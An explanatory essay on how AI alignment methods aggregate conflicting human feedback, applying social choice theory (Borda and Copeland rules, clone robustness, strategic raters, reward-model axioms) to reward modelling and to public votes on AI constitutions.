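A minority can't show how much it cares in these comparisons, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grants makes the 80% of users with high incomes worse off by 1 unit each and the other 20% better off by 10 units each. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grants out, so the chatbot learns to omit them. Siththaranjan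 and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, because different strengths of preference can produce the same choices.

Many developers reduce the minority's influence further by collecting several judgements on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A then wins the example, just as it would if the 40% had not taken part.

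The winner depends on which responses raters compare, as well as on their opinions. If they compare only A and B, A wins. Adding C can put B ahead, because B always beats C and A doesn't. B finishes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the responses the developer draws for comparison, and A finishes first if C makes up less.

A much smaller group can win in the same way. When C makes up 80% of the draws, B needs the support of just over 10% of raters, provided the rest still rank the responses A, B, C. But those raters don't control the draws, which depend on the developer and on the language model that wrote the responses. When the data are pooled, each comparison also counts equally, so someone who judges ten times as many pairs has ten times the weight.

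A dataset can also combine several standards of judgement. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model fitted only to the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time. One fitted to both kinds of judgement did so 25% of the time, because harmful answers often looked helpful.

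Their remedy was to estimate a range of scores for each response and judge it by the bottom of the range. The more successful of two versions cut the rate from 32% to 13% without making the reward model worse at judging helpfulness. Under this method, a response that some raters consider very bad scores poorly even if most like it, which gives small groups something close to a veto.

### Near-duplicate responses

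Standard training follows the Borda count, so it is as vulnerable to clones (near-identical options) as Borda elections are. Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and the number of versions in a dataset may have little relation to what people want. If most of the sampled responses are paraphrases of C, for example, B can overtake A without any rater changing their mind.

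*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method isn't robust to near-duplicates and proposes a weighted version that is. Each response is a point in a space where similar responses are close together, and its weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights.

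In one of their examples, three responses sit at corners of a square.

| Response | Original weight | Weight with a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | | 0.395 |

Most of the near-duplicate's weight comes from the response it resembles. Their combined weight is 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. Without weighting, the two would make up half the dataset.

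The theorem guarantees that a new response changes the existing scores by as little as the developer likes, provided it is close enough to one already in the dataset. It assumes that raters value similar responses similarly and that the dataset accurately reflects how often people prefer each response to every other. It doesn't show how much a typical paraphrase would change the scores.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions focused on romance had the highest average score, but adding near-duplicates put art first. The weighted scores barely changed. The test shows that the problem can occur, but the raters were simulated, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the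 problem is in practice.

Weighting also depends on how the developer measures similarity. If the measure scores two responses as close when people see an important difference between them, the method will discount real information. Weighting also doesn't remove Borda's other effects, so B still wins if A, B and C have equal weights.

### When the reward model overrules everyone

If every voter prefers option A to option B, the Borda count never ranks B above A, but a real reward model can. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests two conditions, or axioms, on linear reward models, which score each response by adding up its numerical features with fixed weights. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to match every unanimous preference. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to agree with the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward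 model can do so.

Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a linear reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula can violate both, as can a wide class of similar methods. An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen even with a single rater. The rater gives the first feature a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1. The squares of the reward model's weights must add up to 1, so the weights can't grow without limit.

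| Response | Features | Value to the rater | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.010 |

The rater prefers Z to Y, but the reward model scores Y higher. X differs greatly from Y and Z in the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature and gets the much finer choice between Y and Z wrong. With several raters, disagreement can limit the weights in the same way, because a large gap between two scores poorly fits the choices of raters who prefer the lower-scoring response.

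More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that both axioms can still fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for simple neural networks of any fixed width with limited weights. In their proof for polynomials, two thirds of the voters disagree with the other third about every pair except one, and the reward model ranks that pair the opposite way from all of them. The proof needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

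In these polynomial examples and in Ge and colleagues' linear one, the two options that everyone ranks the same way are very close together in the feature space. If the features capture what people care about, such errors may do little harm. They matter more if a small difference in features can separate a safe answer from a dangerous one.

Hollender and Kraiczy think the axioms are most relevant when the voters are principles in a constitution. A large group of raters rarely agrees unanimously, but three principles often do. Violating an axiom could then mean rewarding a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

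### Enforcing the axioms

Ge and colleagues designed a replacement called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the most head-to-head victories among those a linear reward model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this rule satisfies both axioms, and the number of feasibility checks grows with the square of the number of responses. Ranking 1,000 responses could therefore take around a million checks.

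The method assumes that each rater's ranking fits some linear reward model, which may not be true. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, valued 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward model can rank them in that order or in reverse, but can never put the middle one first, even if every rater does. Nasipuri and colleagues allow a separate bonus or penalty for each response and look for the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the axioms. Responses outside the dataset have no adjustment, so a second version also tries to reduce the errors that remain when the adjustments are left out. On one dataset of real preferences, it produced 16% fewer violations than the usual linear method.

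Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual fitting method and change the data. They show that a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover differences in every direction equally and the differences are all the same size, though majority consistency can still fail. These conditions are idealised, but the result suggests that developers could prevent some violations by choosing which pairs to show raters.

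Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model to respond in a way that no alternative would beat on average in raters' comparisons, without giving each response a single score. In its simplest form, the method produces a maximal lottery, so it picks the Condorcet winner if there is one.

None of these repairs is designed to help minorities. Majority consistency, Copeland's rule and Nash learning all make A the winner in the 60–40 example, so they remove the influence that Borda gave the smaller group. Pareto optimality protects a minority only when everyone else agrees with it.

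### Strategic raters

Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, 21 of every 60 A supporters can elect A by claiming to prefer C to B whenever they see that pair. B's win rate then falls from 70% to 59.5%, just below A's 60%.

A few raters can do more damage if the developer estimates each person's preferences separately and averages them, because raters can then exaggerate. Suppose nine raters want a caution setting of 2 and a tenth wants 6. If all ten report honestly, the average is 2.4, but the tenth can raise it to 6 by claiming to want 42. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that raters could in principle report arbitrarily misleading preferences and push the AI's behaviour far from the best policy.

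The paper proposes using the median, which stays at 2 in this example whatever the tenth rater claims. Its method first estimates each rater's preferences from their comparisons, and errors in those estimates allow some manipulation. The most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the amount of data, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. The limit is weaker for raters whose comparisons cover few of the AI's possible behaviours.

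*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that two other methods give nobody a reason to misreport, provided the AI's features can represent everyone's preferences. The two methods are a separate vote on each decision the AI faces and random dictatorship.

Theory suggests that resisting manipulation has a drawback, because these methods don't use information that honest raters could have provided. A median or a separate vote doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so low-income students would still lose the vote on Pell Grants. Random dictatorship can overrule even a large majority. A developer that trusts its raters may therefore serve them better with a method that dishonest raters could exploit.

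Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. This protects small groups more directly than the axioms do, but it requires knowing how much each group stands to lose, and a strategic group would exaggerate its potential loss.

### Shared preferences and personalised AI

This matters less if people mostly want the same thing. Halpern and colleagues accept that standard training has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the fitted order matches the order by average benefit if individual differences are independent and follow the same pattern for every response. For questions with a correct answer, treating disagreement as error may be reasonable.

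But raters who agree on most prompts can still be deeply divided on others, and the voting rule matters most on those. Even when raters agree, the reward model may not match their preferences, as the example with one rater shows. Researchers have proved that such failures are possible, but the proofs don't establish how often they occur in the large neural networks that companies use.

A developer could also avoid the vote by adapting the AI to each user. In the 60–40 example, most users would get A and the rest would get B. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a separate reward model, so current methods usually learn a few reward model components shared across users and estimate how much each user values them. A developer could instead train separate reward models for different groups and let users choose between them.

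Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't settle decisions that affect other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods on preferences about who should receive a donated kidney. There is only one kidney, so users can't each get their preferred answer. Even for a personal assistant, someone has to decide which requests it should refuse no matter who asks.

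## What would happen if candidate AI constitutions were put to a vote?

People could vote on complete constitutions to settle what an AI should do for everyone. No AI developer appears to have held such a vote with binding results. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, about the version of Claude's constitution it published in January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic openly says the document, unlike a legal constitution, doesn't come from the governed.

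### Four drafts and 1,000 voters

In this invented example, a thousand people rank four drafts of an AI constitution. P and Q are similar, and both tell the AI to defer to users in most cases. R is cautious, and S is a compromise.

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 300 | P Q S R |
| 270 | Q P S R |
| 360 | R S Q P |
| 70 | S Q R P |

P and Q are almost clones, since all but the last 70 voters rank them next to each other.

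Under plurality, R wins with 360 votes against 300 for P, 270 for Q and 70 for S. Yet R would lose to any other draft head-to-head, by 570 to 430 against P and by 640 to 360 against Q or S. The 70 S voters could change the result only by electing P, their last choice. They would prefer Q, but their votes would bring it only to 340.

In a two-round runoff, P and R advance and P wins by 570 to 430. This time the 70 can change the result to their advantage. If 31 of them vote for Q in the first round, Q beats P by 301 to 300 for a place in the runoff and then beats R by 640 to 360. Those 31 votes are about the square root of the number of voters (32), the usual scale of a close contest.

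In an instant runoff, S drops out first and its 70 ballots move to Q, which then has 340. P drops out next with 300, and Q beats R by 640 to 360. The 70 voters get their second choice without misreporting their preferences. If they had ranked P or R second, Q would have dropped out instead of P, and P would have won, so their second choice decides whether P or Q wins.

Q is also the Condorcet winner. It beats P by 700 to 300, R by 640 to 360 and S by 570 to 430, and the 70 voters can't reverse any of these results. Q wins under the Borda count too, with 3 points for a first place.

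| Draft | From the 300 | From the 270 | From the 360 | From the 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 600 | 810 | 360 | 140 | 1,910 |
| S | 300 | 270 | 720 | 210 | 1,500 |
| P | 900 | 540 | 0 | 0 | 1,440 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1,080 | 70 | 1,150 |

If the 70 ranked Q last, it would still have 1,770 points, more than any other draft could reach with their help. But if a larger bloc of 206 of R's supporters submitted the ranking S R P Q, S would win by 1,706 points to 1,704.

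Under approval voting, any of the four drafts can win when everyone votes sincerely. In the table, everyone approves their favourite, and at most one group also approves its second choice.

| Group that adds a draft | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 270 | 360 | 70 | R |
| The 270 add P | 570 | 270 | 360 | 70 | P |
| The 300 add Q | 300 | 570 | 360 | 70 | Q |
| The 360 add S | 300 | 270 | 360 | 430 | S |

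If the supporters of P and Q all approve both drafts, the two tie with 570 approvals each. Any one of the 70 supporters of S can then elect Q by also approving it.

### Adding, removing and merging drafts

Someone has to decide which drafts go on the ballot before the vote. The table shows which draft would win if one were left off and voters' opinions stayed the same.

| Rule | All four | Without P | Without Q | Without R | Without S |
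|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | R | Q | P | S | R |
| Two-round runoff | P | Q | P | P | Q |
| Instant runoff | Q | Q | P | P | Q |
| Head-to-head votes | Q | Q | P | Q | Q |
| Borda count | Q | Q | P | Q | Q |

Under plurality, an organiser who can remove a single draft can make any of the four win. Even the 70 voters whose favourite is S would get it if the organiser removed R, because R's supporters would move to S. An instant runoff is less sensitive to removals, but removing R still changes the winner from Q to P, although 700 voters prefer Q to P. Under head-to-head votes and the Borda count, Q wins whenever it is on the ballot.

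The Borda count is vulnerable to added drafts instead. The 70 voters can't change the Borda result with their ballots, but they can change it by submitting S2, a slightly worse copy of S. If every voter ranks S2 directly below S, then S beats Q by 2,500 points to 2,480.

An organiser might reasonably merge P and Q because they are similar. If supporters of both accept the merged text, it has 570 votes and wins outright under plurality or either kind of runoff. Merging them prevents a split vote, but the organiser then settles every difference between P and Q without asking the voters.

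In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes that 100 randomly selected Americans choose three AI constitutions every two years. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three to win some federal contracts. AI companies and research organisations could submit drafts, as could members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. A government AI centre would check submissions for missing parts and undue risks.

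With three winners, a minority could secure a place for its draft. If the 100 citizens had the same opinions as the 1,000 voters, 36 of them would favour R. A proportional rule would guarantee R a place if at least 34 citizens approved only R. A company would still make the final choice, and it could adopt R even though most of the citizens preferred each of the other drafts to R.

### Voting on separate principles

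A vote on whole documents has one winner, so it can't guarantee the 70 voters a share of the text. Voters could instead choose separate principles. Justified representation would then protect any like-minded group of at least 1,000/*k* voters, where *k* is the number of principles. The threshold falls from 72 voters with 14 principles to 67 with 15, so the 70 qualify only if the constitution has at least 15. Anthropic's public constitution has 75 principles. At that length, stronger versions of the guarantee would protect the 70 on up to five principles if they agreed on that many.

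The drawback is that popular principles may not fit together. Suppose three equal groups vote on rules for an AI that gives medical advice.

| Group | Answer every question | Give only advice a doctor has checked | Reply at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An AI could follow any one group's choices. It can answer every question with doctor-checked advice if it takes its time, or answer every question immediately if it doesn't wait for a doctor. It can also give checked advice immediately if it declines questions for which it has none. But it can't follow all three rules together, and no group voted for that combination.

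Theorists call this a multiple-election paradox. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe the same pattern when voters fill three political offices, and explain that the winning combination gets its support from voters who agree with only part of it. Suppose each ballot gives a combination one point for every part it agrees with and takes away one point for every part it doesn't. The combination with the most points always wins when voters decide each part separately. In the medical example, "yes" to everything gets one point from each of the three groups, for a total of three. The first group's own choice gets three points from that group but loses one from each of the others, for a total of one.

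Brams and colleagues report in *The paradox of multiple elections* that none of 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County was on the winning side of all 28 propositions on California's 1990 ballot. But 28 yes-or-no questions have 268 million possible combinations of answers, so this is less troubling than it sounds. Hardly anyone would agree with every line of a 75-principle constitution either. It would be more serious if people disliked the winning combination, and *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) notes that the winning combination can lose head-to-head to every other.

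Voting on whole documents and voting on their contents can produce opposite results, which is known as the Ostrogorski paradox. Suppose a cautious constitution and a deferential one disagree on three questions. Of 1,000 voters, 400 take the cautious side on all three. The other 600 form three groups of 200, each of which takes the cautious side on a different question and the deferential side on the other two. If voters weigh the questions equally, the deferential document wins by 600 to 400. But if they vote question by question, the cautious side wins each vote by 600 to 400. The 400 therefore win on all three questions or lose on all three, depending on whether the organiser puts questions or documents on the ballot.

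Separate votes cause fewer problems when people's opinions on one principle don't depend on which others pass. When they do, organisers can hold the votes in sequence, so that people know the earlier results. In the medical example, voters who had already adopted the first two rules could reject "reply at once". But if they had voted on that rule earlier, they would have had to reject a different one, so the order determines what the AI does. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* proves that even fully informed, strategic voters can end up with a combination that almost everyone ranks near the bottom, and that changing the order can't always prevent this.

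### Amending the current text

A company that already has a constitution might hold a vote on whether to replace it. Voters then choose between each draft and the current text, and the organiser may require more than a simple majority to replace it. The table shows which drafts could replace each possible current text.

| Current text | Simple majority | 60% | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | Q | Q |
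| Q | None | None | None |
| R | P, Q or S | Q or S | None |
| S | P or Q | None | None |

If replacing the current text requires a two-thirds vote, 334 voters can block the change. R's 360 supporters could therefore keep R if it were the current text, even though R loses every head-to-head vote. If the requirement is 60% and R is the current text, the 70 are decisive. Q has 640 votes against R, but if 41 of the 70 vote to keep R, Q gets 599 votes, one short of the 600 needed. Under simple majority, Q would win even if all 70 opposed it.

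The order of proposals matters too, even though Q is the Condorcet winner. Suppose R is in force and changes need 60%. If Q comes up first, it replaces R, and S can't replace Q. If S comes up first, it also replaces R, but Q can't replace S because it has only 570 of the 600 votes it needs. A chair who sides with the 70 could get S, their favourite draft, adopted by putting it first. Q's supporters could prevent this by voting against S, but only if they expected a vote on Q to follow.

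Supermajorities do have an advantage when opinions form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. If these were constitutions, a simple majority could always replace the current one, and the voters might never settle. A two-thirds rule needs 16 votes, so no change would pass. More generally, each voter can agree with at most two of the three results in a cycle, so the three majorities can't all be larger than two thirds. But whichever constitution came first would then stay, which gives its author a lasting advantage.

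*Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) bases a full amendment procedure on comparisons with the current text. Each member submits an ideal text, and members can propose compromises once everyone's choices are public. A proposal is eligible if enough members prefer it to the current text. One version of the rule scores each proposal by how much closer it is to each member's ideal than the current text is, and adopts the eligible proposal with the highest median score. Proposals are never matched head-to-head, so they can't form a cycle within a round.

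In one example, a cooperative of five people needs three supporters for an ordinary decision but four for a constitutional amendment, so any two members can block an amendment. The members can change these thresholds, but only by a supermajority. Applying the method to an AI constitution would also require a good measure of the distance between texts, since adding the word "not" hardly changes a document's length but can reverse its meaning.

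Claude's constitution has no comparable procedure. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that Anthropic expects to revise the document but has not said who must approve the changes. The post argues that it is too early to make amendments difficult, and that it would be enough for Anthropic to promise to consult a named employee and the latest Claude model and to disclose any decision to overrule them.

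Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Living constitutions* that the document keep the losing side's wording. If a disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and belongs to an identifiable group, a deliberative body can mark the rule as contested. The constitution then records both the main wording and the minority's, with equal standing. They want the same body to draft both, because a separate author might write the minority's version badly. This way, the 70 could keep their proposal available for a later revision. But the AI still has to act in the meantime, and Beltoft and colleagues leave how it does so to whoever trains or deploys it. It could, for example, present several views, use the main wording by default, or refer the decision to a person.

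### The case for using social choice

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who combine people's conflicting judgements are already making collective choices, and should use social choice theory, which studies how to make them. They expect the resulting system to be fairer, because it takes account of more people, and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers to factual questions, since a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. They warn that improvised methods could marginalise large groups and create conflict.

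The four drafts support the argument that the voting method deserves attention. Plurality would elect a constitution that 640 people like less than either Q or S, while three other methods would elect Q. The argument about accuracy is harder to apply because P and R differ mainly over how much freedom users should have, which no fact can settle. A large group may be good at judging a factual question, such as whether a rule would reduce fraud. As for practicality, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* takes the good test results of Anthropic's public model as a sign that more democratic training is possible, but nobody tested whether people accepted the public constitution as legitimate.

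Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) argue in *Axiomatic Choice* that social choice theory is too narrow for this task because it usually considers only people's preferences over outcomes, while people also care about how a decision is made. Some of R's supporters might accept Q after a fair vote but reject it if the organiser had merged two drafts to help it win. A ranking of the drafts can't express that. This is a reason to let people approve the procedure first, but that vote would also need a procedure. Beltoft and colleagues accept that this problem has no clean solution, because the first rules always come from someone without a democratic mandate to write them.

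Another possibility is to adopt more than one constitution, so that one AI follows Q and another follows R. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of diners who split up and go to different restaurants. This approach works less well for a government that wants one system for all its citizens, and AIs with different goals may come into conflict.

### Expertise and safety limits

Claude's constitution is 84 pages long, and few people could predict how a model trained on it would behave. To address this, Frazier proposes giving the randomly selected citizens three months of training before they choose. Bachmann and colleagues suggest deliberation, or representation by groups with technical knowledge, such as advocacy organisations and regulators. Conitzer and colleagues say more experienced raters could be given extra weight, though they leave open whether ordinary democratic norms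 should apply to AI.

Extra weight can turn a small bloc into a decisive one. Suppose the 70 are safety specialists and each counts as four voters. In the two-round runoff, P and R still reach the final, but R now wins 640 to 570. The case for giving specialists extra weight is stronger if they know more about the drafts' likely effects than if they only hold different values, and a ballot doesn't show which is true.

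Voters might also choose a dangerous constitution. Beltoft and colleagues propose fixing human rights and certain hard limits in advance and having a committee of developers and citizens decide on other rules. They simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 25 developers and 25 citizens drawn by lot. Dishonest citizens proposed harmful rules and voted for them if they had a seat. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted rules were harmless. When 55% of citizens were dishonest, at least 95% of runs passed, but when 60% were, more than a quarter failed.

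This result is less reassuring because Beltoft and colleagues assume that every developer is honest. With 60% of citizens dishonest, about 15 of the 50 committee members are too. A harmful rule gets about 14 votes from them and five from honest members who misjudge it, well short of the 25 it needs. If every citizen is dishonest, it gets about 27 and passes. Giving developers three quarters of the seats makes the system safe however many citizens are dishonest, but it also lets developers outvote citizens on everything, a loss of citizen power that Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that each rule is either harmful or harmless and that honest members judge this correctly 85% of the time, but the supporters of P and R disagree about what counts as harm.

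A developer could instead remove unsafe drafts before the vote, but whoever screens the drafts could then choose among the possible winners, as the table of missing drafts shows. Publishing the screening criteria before anyone submits a draft would reduce that power. Having a government set the criteria could raise legal problems in the United States. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of these documents runs into the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

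### Who counts as a voter?

Bachmann and colleagues would include everybody an AI affects, which can mean the whole public. Most votes would therefore need a sample, and chance can change the result. If 30% of the public favoured P and 27% favoured Q, about one in ten random panels of 1,000 people would put Q ahead of P. If the other preferences stayed the same, Q would then win the two-round runoff. In an open online vote, people can also vote more than once, and Conitzer and colleagues recommend considering whether a rule rewards this. In the two-round runoff, 31 fake accounts voting for Q would have the same effect as 31 real voters.

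Changing who gives feedback also changes the AI. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares language models trained on different selections of human feedback, using Anthropic's public constitution as the standard. A model trained on feedback from a panel chosen to resemble American adults ranked above one trained on the full dataset under all five methods of combining the results, including Borda and Copeland, so the choice of people mattered more here than the choice among those methods. But another language model judged the models, and the standard came from a panel of Americans, so the test favours feedback from people like that panel.

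Some groups may need more weight than others because an AI affects them more. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to decide those weights too, perhaps through a council that takes expert advice, so that developers can't use technical arguments to override everyone else. Conitzer and colleagues add that small children and animals can't easily express preferences and might need somebody to represent them.

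Companies may not want to give up the decision yet. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do it today because legislatures are too slow. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes him, objects that companies decide what to do with any input they collect, and that they ask people how to adjust the technology but not whether to build it.

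A ballot with only P, Q, R and S also gives voters no way to reject all four. Bachmann and colleagues treat permission to develop an AI for a particular purpose as the first collective decision, before anyone discusses its rules, and accept that people may refuse. An organiser could add "none of these" as a fifth option, but would also have to say what happens if it wins.
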